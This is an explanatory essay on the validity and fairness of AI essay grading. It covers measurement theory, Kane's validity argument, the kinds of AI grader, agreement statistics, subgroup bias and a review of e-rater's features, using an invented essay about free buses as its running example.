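# Validity and Fairness of AI Grading: Content, Construct and Subgroup Evidence

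## What validity and fairness mean, and how AI graders work

AI grading is the use of computer systems to score answers that test takers write themselves, such as essays and short explanations, rather than choose from a list. Specialists in educational measurement call these answers constructed responses. Companies have sold computer scoring of essays since the late 1990s. The early systems counted features of the text and combined the counts into a score. Many newer ones rely on large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The term "AI grader" covers all of these systems. Anyone who relies on an AI grader's score needs to know whether it means what they think it means (validity) and whether it means the same thing for every test taker (fairness).

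In an invented example, a state gives its 15-year-olds two short newspaper articles about bus fares and asks: "Should the city make its buses free? Argue for one side, using evidence from the articles." Raters score the essays from 1 to 6 using a rubric, a set of written criteria that rewards a clear position, accurate use of the articles, an answer to the other side, and control of written English. The examiners want to measure the ability to argue in writing from sources. That ability is the test's construct, meaning the knowledge, skill or ability the test is intended to measure.

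### Content, criterion and construct validity

For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly judged a test by its correlations. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the problem of validity as whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure". In 1946 J. P. Guilford wrote that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, a history from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, quotes both remarks. Guilford's definition has the awkward result that if scores on the bus essay rise with parents' income, the essay is a valid test of parents' income.

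Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and identified four types of validity. In their classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) grouped two of these, predictive and concurrent validity, as criterion-oriented validity. This left the three types that textbooks went on to teach: content, criterion and construct validity.

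Content validity concerns whether the tasks are a good sample of the field. For the bus essay, teachers would compare the question and rubric with the curriculum. They might well object that one question about transport covers too little of the arguing a pupil should be able to do.

Criterion validity is how well scores match an independent measure. The examiners could correlate essay scores with teachers' ratings of coursework from the same month (concurrent validity) or with grades in next year's history course (predictive validity). This only works if the criterion is trustworthy, and teachers' ratings have faults too.

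Construct validity is for attributes that no single criterion or body of content fully defines. Arguing from sources seems to be one, since no measure of it is universally accepted. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the investigator writes down a set of linked predictions about how the attribute should behave, called a nomological network, and then tests them. For example, pupils who have just spent a term on argument should outscore similar pupils who have not, and essay scores should correlate much more with scores on other argument tasks than with typing speed. A failed prediction may mean that the test does not measure the attribute, that the theory of the attribute is wrong, or that the study was flawed, so no single correlation can establish or refute construct validity.

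### Messick's single concept and its two threats

Samuel Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* criticised the division of validity into content, criterion and construct validity as fragmented and incomplete. The division makes it easy for a publisher to pick whichever kind is easiest to show. Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, argued that content coverage and correlations with a criterion are both evidence about what a score means. Both therefore belong inside construct validity, along with evidence about the social consequences of using the score. He distinguished six aspects of construct validity: content, the processes behind people's answers, the structure of the scores, generalisability, relations to outside measures, and consequences. In his view, no single aspect could stand in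 for the whole.

Messick also held that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people take based on that meaning, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions, so whether their meaning carries over from one population to another has to be checked each time.

Two problems can distort what a score means. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses part of the construct. A rater or program that scored the bus essays only for grammar and vocabulary would miss the argument. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The task may be harder than it should be for a pupil from a village with no buses, who may struggle for things to write, and easier for a pupil whose class debated free buses the week before. Graders can also add irrelevant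 variance. If an AI grader rewards length itself, a pupil can gain marks by padding.

Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment, often together, and conceded that deciding what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". The bus essay raises the same difficulty. Its rubric mentions control of written English, so deducting marks for faulty grammar is legitimate. If a social studies exam used the same two articles only to find out what pupils had understood about public transport, that deduction would be construct-irrelevant, and an unchanged grader that worked well for the first exam would give invalid scores on the second.

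### The 2014 *Standards*

Much of this thinking went into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published together since 1966. The 2014 edition defines validity as how strongly "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that a proposed use depends on. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. The definition also keeps a reform that began in the 1970s, when theorists stopped matching one type of validity to each type of test, such as content validity to achievement tests.

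Under this definition, a grader can be called valid only for a particular use of its scores. Scores on the bus essay might be good enough for a teacher to identify which pupils need practice with evidence, but nowhere near good enough for deciding who graduates. Each use needs its own support, for which the committee identified five possible sources.

Evidence based on test content, formerly called content validity, shows whether the articles, the question and the rubric cover arguing from sources as the curriculum defines it.

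Response processes are what happens between the question and the score. Pupils may weigh the two articles, or they may reproduce an introduction they memorized. The committee also included raters in this category. If raters are supposed to apply certain criteria, someone should check that they do, and that features such as handwriting don't sway them. The same check applies to an AI grader because it takes the rater's place, but it requires methods other than interviews.

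Internal structure is how the parts of a score relate to one another. If the examiners report separate marks for evidence and for language, and the two always rise and fall together, reporting both probably adds little information. This source of evidence suits tests with many questions, because a single essay with a single score has hardly any internal structure to examine.

Evidence from relations to other variables includes the old criterion studies and what psychologists call convergent and discriminant evidence. Scores for argument should correlate more strongly with other measures of argument than with measures of something else, such as spelling. Agreement between an AI grader and human raters fits most naturally in this category.

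The last source of evidence is consequences, and one of the committee's examples concerns machine scoring. A school system that moves to computer scoring of essays to make grading more consistent gives up the educational benefit of training its teachers to grade more consistently. The committee counts a bad consequence against validity only if it traces back to a source of invalidity, such as underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. Any other bad consequence may still be a good reason not to use the test, but it is a matter of policy.

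No use of a score needs all five sources of evidence, but strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. A validity argument sets out the whole chain of claims, from response to score to use, to make such gaps visible.

The *Standards* contain no special section for computer-based tests. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025) point out in *Technology-Based Assessment* that these tests must meet the same requirements of validity, reliability and fairness as any other. One problem the revisers of the *Standards* identified, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, is the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate applications such as automated essay scoring.

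Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychometrician, rejects defining validity by the evidence for an interpretation. He holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, and a judgment based on the evidence may be right or wrong. This standard is demanding for AI graders. Suppose that pupils who argue well also tend to write long essays, and that a grader scores by length. Its scores could track human scores closely, but a better argument of the same length would not raise them, so on Borsboom's view they would not measure argument at all. Followers of Messick would also object to this grader, on grounds of underrepresentation, so in this case the two camps disagree more about what "validity" means than about the grader.

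### Fairness

The 1999 edition of the *Standards* described "limited or no consensus" on what fairness in testing is and left most of it outside the test developer's job, according to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*. The committee for the 2014 edition gave fairness a foundational chapter alongside validity and reliability. It defined a fair test as one that reflects the same construct for all test takers and whose scores have the same meaning for everyone in the intended population. ETS's guidance on fairness review quotes the committee's statement that "fairness is a fundamental validity issue" and treats fairness as the extent to which inferences and actions based on scores are valid for diverse groups.

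Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee, summarised the chapter in AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*. Her list includes access for everyone in the intended population and the removal of irrelevant sources of performance. Access means, for example, that a blind pupil gets the bus articles in a form that a screen reader can handle, because eyesight is not part of arguing from sources.

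Irrelevant sources of performance are harder to identify, because a gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself show unfairness. The groups may differ in the skill the examiners want to measure. Suppose pupils who learned English as a second language average half a point less on the bus essay. Some of that gap may reflect real errors, which raters must count under the rubric. Some may come from a grader that marks down correct but unusual phrasing, which is unfair. Statistical definitions of fair scoring are meant to separate these two parts of the gap.

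ETS holds that relevant test content is necessarily fair, while irrelevant content may or may not be, depending partly on whether it affects everyone to about the same extent. A grader that gives too much credit for length produces partly invalid scores for everybody, and it is also unfair if one group writes longer essays at the same quality of argument. The claim about relevant content applies less well to scoring, because every line of a rubric can be relevant and the grader can still apply it less accurately to some pupils' writing than to others'.

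### How AI graders work

A grader's task depends on the mark scheme. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes two main kinds for written answers. Under a points-based scheme, the marker counts the creditworthy elements in the response. The question "Give two costs of free buses that the first article mentions" would work this way. Under a levels-based scheme, the marker decides which level's description best fits the response, then chooses an exact mark within that level. The bus essay needs a levels-based scheme, with either one holistic description for each level or separate descriptions for qualities such as evidence and language.

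Research on machine scoring is divided in roughly the same way. Systems for short answers have to recognise one idea in many wordings. Systems for essays have mostly scored writing quality rather than content, in pieces of about 300 words, often written by learners of English. The bus essay falls between the two, because a pupil can write well and still misreport both articles.

The oldest AI graders are feature-based. Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher at the University of Connecticut, began work on Project Essay Grade in late 1964. The method starts from a training set of essays that people have already scored. A program measures surface features of each essay, such as the number of words or of subordinate clauses, and a regression then looks for the weights that best reproduce the human scores:

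predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. The regression picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and human scores over the training set. The formula then scores new essays. If the weight on word count came out at 0.004, another 100 words would raise a bus essay's score by 0.4 points, whatever the words were. Page called measurable features like word count "proxes" because they only approximate the qualities a reader cares about. Computing cost too much in the 1960s for schools to use the program, and Page set it aside for about two decades.

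ETS put its own feature-based grader, e-rater, into commercial use in February 1999. Its features are closer to the terms a writing teacher uses, and include errors of grammar and usage, organisation, and word choice. In graders of this type, people design the features and the machine learns only the weights. The same essay always gets the same score, and an expert can work out exactly why it got that score. Williamson notes that the designers control whether the features are relevant to the construct. I think their control is more limited than this suggests if we consider the weights as well as the features. When long essays in the training set tend to be good, length can get a heavy weight even if no examiner thinks it is part of arguing well.

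A deep neural network trained on marked responses does not use designed features. People choose the network's structure and the essays to train it on. The network then learns from the human marks which features of an essay should affect the score, and by how much, by adjusting parameters that may number in the millions. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the same essay gets the same score each time, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it got that score.

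Fine-tuned graders start from a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned from a very large body of general text. The developers typically add an output that produces a score, then continue training the model on, say, 2,000 bus essays with human scores, which adjusts what it has already learned. People choose the base model and the scored essays, and the machine learns the rest over the two stages of training. The grader's developers usually don't control the first stage.

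A prompted grader is a general-purpose LLM that is given the question, the articles, the rubric and the pupil's essay and asked for a score, with no training on scored essays. The examiners design only the prompt. According to Williamson, the attraction is that one system can serve many tasks and populations, whereas the other approaches need a dedicated grader for each.

A prompted grader can give the same essay different scores, because an LLM produces text by drawing each next piece from a set of probabilities. Suppose that, where the score should appear, the model gives "4" a probability of 55%, "3" a probability of 40% and "5" a probability of 5%. If the program draws from these probabilities unchanged, two submissions of one essay will often get different scores. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a 4 rises to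 about 65% and the chance of a 3 falls to about 34%. At zero, the program should always choose the most likely option, but Williamson reports that researchers have seen outputs vary even then. Companies also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so a grader that an exam board checked in March may have changed by June.

Scores can be repeatable without being valid. For example, a program that only counted commas would always give the bus essay the same score.

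Williamson compares the four types on several properties:

| Property | Feature-based grader | Neural network trained on marked responses | Fine-tuned grader | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how a mark arises | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marks rest on construct-relevant features | Designers control this | Unknown until someone investigates | Unknown until someone investigates | Unknown until someone investigates |
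| Same response, same output | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Reliability of the marks | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| Builders can fully specify the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Builders control the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Possible bias learned from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

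The entry "Not necessarily" for fine-tuned graders covers two designs. A BERT-style model with a numerical output involves no random draw, so it normally gives the same score when it grades a response again. A fine-tuned model that writes its score as text can give a different score each time, as a prompted model can.

The "No" for bias learned from human marking applies only if the prompt contains no human-marked essays. Examiners often add a few as examples of each level, which introduces any bias in those marks. But human marks also reflect the examiners' shared understanding of what "accurate use of the articles" means in a real essay, and a grader given none has only the wording of the rubric to go on.

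## What an argument for a machine's score has to show

Suppose an AI grader gives a pupil's bus essay a 4, and the state excuses every pupil with a 4 or above from an extra writing course. Anyone who defends excusing this pupil makes a series of claims, from "this essay deserves a 4" to "this pupil doesn't need the course". A later claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. In 1992 the American psychometrician Michael Kane proposed that testers set out such claims in order and gather evidence for each. He called the steps inferences.

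According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024), Kane thought that users of any standardised test make at least three inferences: scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. The decision about the pupil depends on all three.

### From one essay to a decision

The scoring inference goes from the essay to its score of 4. It assumes that the rubric suits the task and that the grader applies it accurately and without bias. A human rater can fail here through tiredness or dislike of the pupil's opinion, while AI graders fail in other ways. A feature-based grader may give points for length. A fine-tuned grader may have learned the raters' bad habits along with their judgment. A prompted grader may treat any mention of the articles as "accurate use of the articles". Any of them may misgrade an essay unlike those its developers tested, such as one that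 just copies out the two articles.

Generalisation is the inference from this 4 to the average score the pupil would get across many similar tasks, days and acceptable graders. A grader trained only on bus essays may have learned to look for "congestion" and "fares", which won't help it score an essay on school uniforms. The inference is also weaker if a prompted grader gives the same essay a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow. Less obviously, a grader can make scores generalise better by measuring the wrong thing.

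A length bonus can make scores more consistent across topics but a worse measure of skill at argument, as some invented figures show. Suppose pupils' lasting skill at argument contributes a variance of 0.5 to their scores, and the luck of the topic and the day contributes another 0.5. Scores on two different topics then correlate at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. If a bonus for length adds a further 0.5 of variance, and how much pupils write is a stable habit unrelated to how well they argue, the correlation between topics rises to (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.67. But the correlation between scores and skill at argument falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Researchers who checked only consistency across topics would count the length bonus as an improvement.

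Extrapolation is the inference from how well pupils argue in test essays to how well they argue outside the test, for instance in a history essay written over two weeks. The inference fails if an AI grader misses something that matters outside the test, such as whether the sources support the claim. It can also fail later if the grader changes how people write. If teachers discover that the grader gives higher scores to paragraphs beginning "Some people argue", pupils will start writing them, and test scores will rise while history essays stay the same. A correlation between test scores and coursework calculated before the discovery would then be out of date.

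The decision needs further support, because an accurate score can still be a poor basis for action. Whether the decision is sound also depends on where the cut score is set and how the grader's errors vary along the scale. A regression fitted by least squares gives fewer very high and very low scores than human raters do, because it moves uncertain predictions towards the average. That may do little harm when the cut score is in the middle of the scale. But if the state also gave a scholarship to every pupil with a 6, hardly any pupils might qualify under the same grader.

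Burstein and LaFlair stress that the inferences build on one another. If the scoring system is biased against a group, or its developers trained it in a way that misses the construct, the argument fails even if the evidence for the later steps is good.

In 2008 Carol Chapelle and colleagues applied Kane's approach to TOEFL, the English test for university applicants, and arrived at six inferences. They added domain definition at the start, the claim that the test's tasks call on abilities people need in the setting of interest. They renamed scoring "evaluation" and added "utilisation" at the end, the claim that scores are meaningful to their users and have a good effect on teaching. They also added explanation, the claim that performance on the test is due to the construct. Explanation is probably the hardest of the six for AI graders, since a grader that scores by length could satisfy most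 of the others and still fail this one.

### Five areas of evaluation

David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, then at ETS, used Chapelle's inferences in 2012 to work out how to evaluate automated scoring. (This is not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) Their framework has five areas:

- **Fit with the construct.** Examiners compare what the grader measures with the construct and the rubric. This supports explanation.
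- **Agreement with human raters.** The grader and the raters score the same essays. This supports evaluation.
- **Relations to independent measures.** Machine scores should relate sensibly to results from elsewhere, such as coursework grades. This supports extrapolation.
- **Generalisability.** Scores should hold up on other tasks of the same kind.
- **Use and consequences.** This includes telling schools what the grader does well and badly, and supports utilisation.

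Domain definition is absent, which is reasonable because it mostly concerns the choice of task. Whether the bus question calls for the right kind of arguing doesn't depend on who or what marks the answers.

For a long time, agreement received far more attention than the other four areas. In their 2013 report on the first independent contest between automated essay scorers, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine systems on eight sets of American school essays. Burstein and LaFlair describe the report as a study of the evaluation inference, and note that it did not consider construct validity or generalisability. Perelman writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates of essay-scoring software originally defended it by saying it could reproduce human scores, and that this defence proved insufficient.

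### What agreement can support

In 2013 David Williamson distinguished four ways machine scores might relate to human scores: prediction, complement, replication and improvement. The distinction is useful because the same agreement figure can be good evidence for one and almost irrelevant to another.

If a developer claims only that the machine can predict the score a human would give, regardless of how it does so, the right evidence is agreement between machine and human scores on essays kept out of training.

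When a machine complements human raters, it measures part of the construct and they measure the rest. The program might score grammar and vocabulary in the bus essay while raters judge the argument. Very high agreement between the two could count against this arrangement, because a machine that duplicates the rater's score adds little to it. The examiners would need evidence that each part of the score measures what it should, and that the combined score relates more closely to some outside measure than the rater's score alone does.

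Replication means that the machine scores an essay on the same grounds as a trained rater. To check this, the examiners would have to test which parts of an essay affect the score. If they remove the pupil's response to the opposing argument and leave the rest of the essay unchanged, the machine's score should fall about as much as a rater's would.

If a developer claims that machine scores are better than human ones, agreement between the two can't establish it. The essays that matter are those where the scores differ, because there the developer is claiming that the human score is wrong. Testing that claim requires a third standard, such as the consensus of an expert panel or the pupils' later work.

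Evidence that a grader agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other supports only a claim of prediction, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of replication.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) points out that a high correlation doesn't show that two scores measure the same thing. Reliable reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly, but that doesn't justify replacing a mathematics test with a reading test.

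They also argue that a disagreement between two human raters differs from one between a machine and a rater. If a scoring centre assigns essays to raters at random, a difference between two raters' scores reflects the quirks of those two people and can be related to the pupils' characteristics only by chance. A difference between a machine's score and a rater's also reflects the rater's quirks, but it may include a systematic difference between machine and human scoring, which can vary with the pupils' characteristics.

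Measured by average squared difference, a machine can agree with human raters much better than they agree with one another and still score one group of pupils too low. Suppose an essay's human true score is the average it would get from very many qualified raters, and each actual rating equals this score plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. The average squared difference between two raters is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Now suppose a machine gives 80% of pupils their exact true score but scores the other 20%, who all learned English late, 0.4 points too low. Its average squared difference from a single rater is 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.4² = 0.282, well below the 0.50 between two raters.

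The example assumes that the raters are fair. If they all mark unusual phrasing too harshly, their scores will agree with each other and with those of a machine that copies them, so comparing the scores could not reveal the error.

### The human ratings underneath

For this reason, McCaffrey and colleagues say that the evidence for an automated score is often no stronger than the evidence for the human ratings behind it. They want a testing programme to establish the ratings before it builds the grader. They use a list from Bennett and Zhang's *Validity and Automated Scoring* (2016) to describe what that involves.

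Part of the list concerns the pupils, the rubric and the human raters. Pupils who answer the bus question should be weighing evidence and arguing, the rubric should capture the whole construct, and raters should follow the rubric. Raters should also agree closely with one another and accurately score unusual essays, such as a brilliant argument written as a letter from a bus driver.

The list also requires evidence that ratings of the bus essay predict ratings on other tasks of the same kind and are related to other indicators of the skill. All of this should hold for each important group of pupils.

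These demands are heavy, and they apply before anyone examines the machine. McCaffrey and colleagues observe that agreement with human ratings is often the only evidence offered for automated scores. Readers then cannot tell whether the grader has learned to predict good ratings or bad ones.

The ETS guide treats validation as a cycle in which a programme carries out a procedure, documents it and evaluates the result. It applies the cycle to the task, the conditions in which pupils respond, the rating and the reported score. Automated rating involves extracting information from the essay and turning it into a score, and either step can go wrong independently. A scoring program might miscount spelling errors, or count them correctly but give them too much weight.

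### Why opaque graders need more evidence

With a feature-based grader, experts can inspect both the features and their weights. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that experts review how each feature relates to the construct and check that the weights match the importance of what the features represent. In one of their guide's two fictitious case studies, an essay grader gives most weight to features for organisation and development because the task is about building an argument, and an examiner who disagrees can point to the weight in question.

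An embedding-based grader uses a language model to convert each essay into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the text. A second model learns to predict human scores from the list. An examiner can't tell which numbers, if any, correspond to "organisation" or "use of evidence". The ETS guide allows for inputs with no direct link to the construct, but says it is then even more important to establish the indirect link through the human scores used for training.

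Prompted graders lack even this indirect link, unless the prompt includes marked examples. The 2021 guide explicitly covers only systems built to predict human ratings, because ETS used no others. It also says that a scoring system should give the same response the same rating every time, and that any failure to do so should be corrected before use. Some variation is part of a prompted grader's design, so examiners have to measure it and decide how much they can accept.

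The table compares what examiners need to find out about each kind of scoring. The first two columns of answers are based on McCaffrey and colleagues, and the other two apply the same reasoning to newer graders.

| Question | Human raters | Feature-based grader | Embedding-based grader | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores depend on the construct? | Review of the rubric and of how raters apply it | Expert review of features and weights | Experiments and studies of the model, since nobody can read the inputs | The same, plus checks that the model follows the rubric in the prompt |
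| Are scores repeatable? | Second ratings; old essays mixed in with new ones to detect drift | The same essay returns the same score | The same check, repeated if the language model changes | Repeated scoring of many essays; new checks after any change of model or prompt |
| Do scores match sound ratings? | Comparison with expert consensus scores | Agreement on essays kept out of training | Agreement on essays kept out of training | Agreement on a sample that people must score specially |
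| Where might bias come from? | Raters' experiences and beliefs | Raters' bias; choice and weighting of features | Raters' bias; the language model's training text | The model's training; the wording and any examples in the prompt |
| What happens with odd essays? | Raters train on unusual examples | The system detects unusual input | The same | The same, plus tests with essays that contain instructions to the grader |

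The list grows towthe right because examiners have to replace inspection with experiments. They can read the weight given to length directly from a regression formula. To learn how length affects a prompted grader's scores, they have to lengthen many essays without improving them, score both versions several times and compare the averages. They then have to identify any other irrelevant features that might matter and test each one separately.

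Human raters are opaque too, so it is reasonable to ask whether this is unfair to machines. Part of the answer is that human ratings also face a long list of demands. The other part is that a single model's quirks can affect more pupils. If 50 raters share the bus essays at random and one of them marks down long sentences, that affects about one pupil in 50, and a second rating may expose it. If one model scores the whole state and marks down long sentences, that affects everyone who writes them, and a second run of the same model will probably repeat the error.

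### Scoring alone or alongside people

How much of this evidence is needed depends on how the machine's score is used. A machine that is the only scorer needs a stronger case than one that checks a human rating.

The pupils whom the imaginary machine underscored by 0.4 points lose different amounts depending on how the state uses the machine's score, even though the machine's error is the same. If the machine scores alone, they lose the full 0.4. If the state averages its score with a fair human rating, they lose 0.2. If only the human rating counts, and the machine just calls for another reader when it disagrees by more than a point, most of these pupils lose nothing, though the state pays for some unnecessary readings.

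The two case studies in the ETS guide differ in a similar way. The first is an admissions test with about 10,000 candidates a month. Its essay score is the average of a human and a machine score, and people resolve large discrepancies between the two. Five per cent of responses also get a second human rating for quality control. The second is a social studies test with short written answers, where people score answers to each question only during its trial. Later changes in pupils' answers could easily go unnoticed. For example, if a class learned a correct new way of explaining a historical event, their answers might no longer contain the keywords the system had relied on.

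McCaffrey and colleagues set no universal threshold for accuracy. They say the right one depends on the construct, the design of the test, the use of the scores and the harm that could follow. Validity still matters when stakes are low. Each error then does less harm, which may justify less evidence, but the stakes don't change what the score measures.

### An objection from the classroom

In *Trustworthy Automated Essay Scoring without Explicit Construct Validity* (2018), Patti West-Smith, Stephanie Butler and Elijah Mayfield of Turnitin, a company that sells writing and plagiarism-detection software to schools, argued that this style of defence is a poor fit for much of modern AI grading. They said it developed around hand-made features and psychometric research. Newer algorithms have no such features. Many teachers also use the software to help pupils improve a draft, which is a very different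 purpose from certifying what pupils can do.

The point about features is strong. If a validity argument must trace each input to a line of the rubric, no deep neural network could ever have one, however well it scored. The requirement would rule out a grader because of how its developers built it, whatever its scores meant. It would also make older systems look more valid than they may be, because an examiner can approve a feature called "development" without knowing whether the program measures development or merely counts paragraphs.

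However, Kane's approach doesn't require hand-made features. The explanation inference needs evidence that differences in the construct produce the differences in scores, and experiments can provide some of that evidence for any grader. So the objection applies only to expert review of features, and doesn't show that an argument about the construct is unnecessary.

Classroom use changes which inferences matter. If a teacher uses the machine's comments on a draft and then marks the final essay personally, it hardly matters whether the score on the draft generalises to other topics. A wrong score is also easier to correct, because the teacher knows the pupil and can overrule the machine.

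The explanation inference, however, may matter more in the classroom than in an exam. Pupils get only one score in an exam, but when they revise with the software they see a score after each change and will tend to keep whatever raised it. If padding raises the score, they will learn to pad. West-Smith and colleagues are right that classroom software needs its own standard of evidence, but that standard should include some check that scores rise because the argument has improved and not just because the wording has changed.

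### Responsible AI and the next *Standards*

Burstein and LaFlair propose widening the argument by joining validation to "responsible AI", the principles and practices that people in many industries use to limit harm from AI systems. Both work for Duolingo, and their main example is the company's English test.

They borrow much of the structure from a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bus essay, governing would include deciding who may approve a new version of the grader. The state would map the risks of this particular use, measure accuracy and bias, and plan how to manage any problems it finds, for example by sending essays back to human raters.

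This adds responsibility for noticing when the model has changed, which Kane's inferences leave out. A validity argument describes why a score deserves trust at one time, but it doesn't assign anyone to check for later changes. That is a practical gap for prompted graders, because they depend on models that other companies update.

Burstein and LaFlair also distinguish direct harms, which damage the meaning of scores (for instance by adding construct-irrelevant variance), from indirect ones, such as the carbon emissions of large models or the loss of raters' jobs. Indirect harms don't affect validity but are still the test maker's responsibility. The 2014 *Standards* similarly distinguish consequences that count against validity from those that are a matter of policy.

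Their account of the explanation inference is less convincing. They argue that training a grader on essays that people scored with a construct-relevant rubric ties the grader strongly to the construct. McCaffrey and colleagues reject this step as insufficient.

Professional bodies have taken a similar approach to Burstein and LaFlair. The International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) issued joint guidelines for digital assessment in 2022. According to Burstein and LaFlair, these cover test design, measurement and security, and treat data governance in more detail than the *Standards* do. In 2024 the ATP issued guidance on AI policies for testing organisations, which covers risk assessment, human involvement, the handling of changes, validity and reliability. Burstein and LaFlair nonetheless find no consensus on a responsible-AI framework for assessment.

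The 2014 *Standards* address automated scoring. Under them, test makers should look for bias in scores, link scores to the construct and control the quality of machine scoring. But the *Standards* predate prompted graders by years and are now being revised. The three sponsoring organisations named the revision committee in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation.

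By spring 2026 the committee had proposals to present. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a 10 April session on the foundations chapters, one of three that AERA and NCME held jointly to update their members and invite comments. Another covered major changes proposed for the operations chapters. Those chapters include scoring, so any new requirements for AI graders would naturally go there.

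## Expert review of tasks, rubrics and what the grader takes into account

To review the content of an ordinary exam, teachers and subject specialists can list what the syllabus requires and note which items each question calls for. They also check which items the rubric rewards, because a skill that earns no marks doesn't affect the score. In their framework for traditional exams, which Williamson reproduces, Shaw and Crisp ask whether the tasks get pupils to show the intended constructs and sample enough of what the syllabus treats as important.

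Suppose the syllabus for the bus essay expects pupils to take a position, select evidence, report it accurately, answer objections and write clearly. The specialists might agree that the question requires all of this but notice that the rubric gives as much credit for accurately reporting a trivial fact as a telling one. The score would then not reflect how well pupils select evidence. The examiners could fix this by adding a line to the rubric and some examples to the raters' training.

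Adding a line to the rubric may not change an AI grader's scores. A feature-based grader contains features and weights but no rubric, so the new line affects its scores only if people re-mark the training essays and some feature tracks the difference. The machine's scores can therefore cover only part of the domain even when the question and rubric cover all of it, and specialists who review only the question and rubric will miss the gap.

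Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, list the content evidence that each kind of scoring needs. Experts review the question and rubric for human raters, and the features and weights for graders with designed features. The paper lists no content evidence for graders that use embeddings or for prompted graders.

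### What e-rater counts

ETS has published enough about e-rater for outsiders to attempt an expert review. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) describe a version with ten features and test it on more than 25,000 essays by school pupils and by candidates for the GMAT and TOEFL.

Four of the features are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammar errors, the program uses counts of neighbouring word pairs in a large body of edited text. It flags pairs in the essay that are improbable by those counts, so it can flag a correct but unusual phrase. It calculates each rate by adding one to the number of errors, dividing by the number of words and taking the logarithm. Adding one avoids zeros, but it gives longer error-free essays lower error rates than shorter ones. Before the logarithm, an error-free essay of 100 words has a rate of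 0.01, while one of 300 words has a rate of about 0.003.

The organisation feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. Missing elements lower the value, but a fourth main point does not raise it. The development feature is the average length of the elements the program finds. Two more features measure how common the words are and how many letters they have.

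The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays people have already scored. For each score level, the program gives every word a weight:

weight = (F / F_max) × log(N / n)

F is the number of times the word occurs in training essays at that level, and F_max is the count for the most frequent word there. N is the number of training essays at all levels, and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 150 of 600 bus essays contain "congestion". If the word occurs 30 times in the level 6 essays, where the most frequent word occurs 120 times, its weight is 30/120 × log(4), or about 0.35. At level 2, where it occurs 5 times and the most frequent word occurs 100 times, its weight is about 0.07. "Bus" occurs in all 600 essays, so its weight is zero, since log(1) = 0. The program then calculates which level's vocabulary the new essay most resembles, and how closely it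 resembles the vocabulary at the top level.

A pupil who writes that free buses would worsen congestion, "as the first article says", can use the same words as one who correctly reports that the article says the opposite. The features can't tell them apart. Setting the bus essay's rubric beside the ten features gives this result:

| What the rubric rewards | Nearest e-rater features | What they miss |
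|---|---|---|
| A clear position | Organisation | Whether the position is clear and stays the same throughout |
| Accurate use of the articles | The two comparisons of vocabulary | Whether the pupil reports the articles correctly |
| An answer to the other side | None | Whether there is an answer, and whether it is any good |
| Control of written English | The four error rates, word frequency, word length | Errors the program can't detect |

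A reply to an objection may raise the score if the program labels it a main point. But a pupil who develops one argument in depth and answers the strongest objection to it may score lower on organisation than a pupil who lists three thin arguments.

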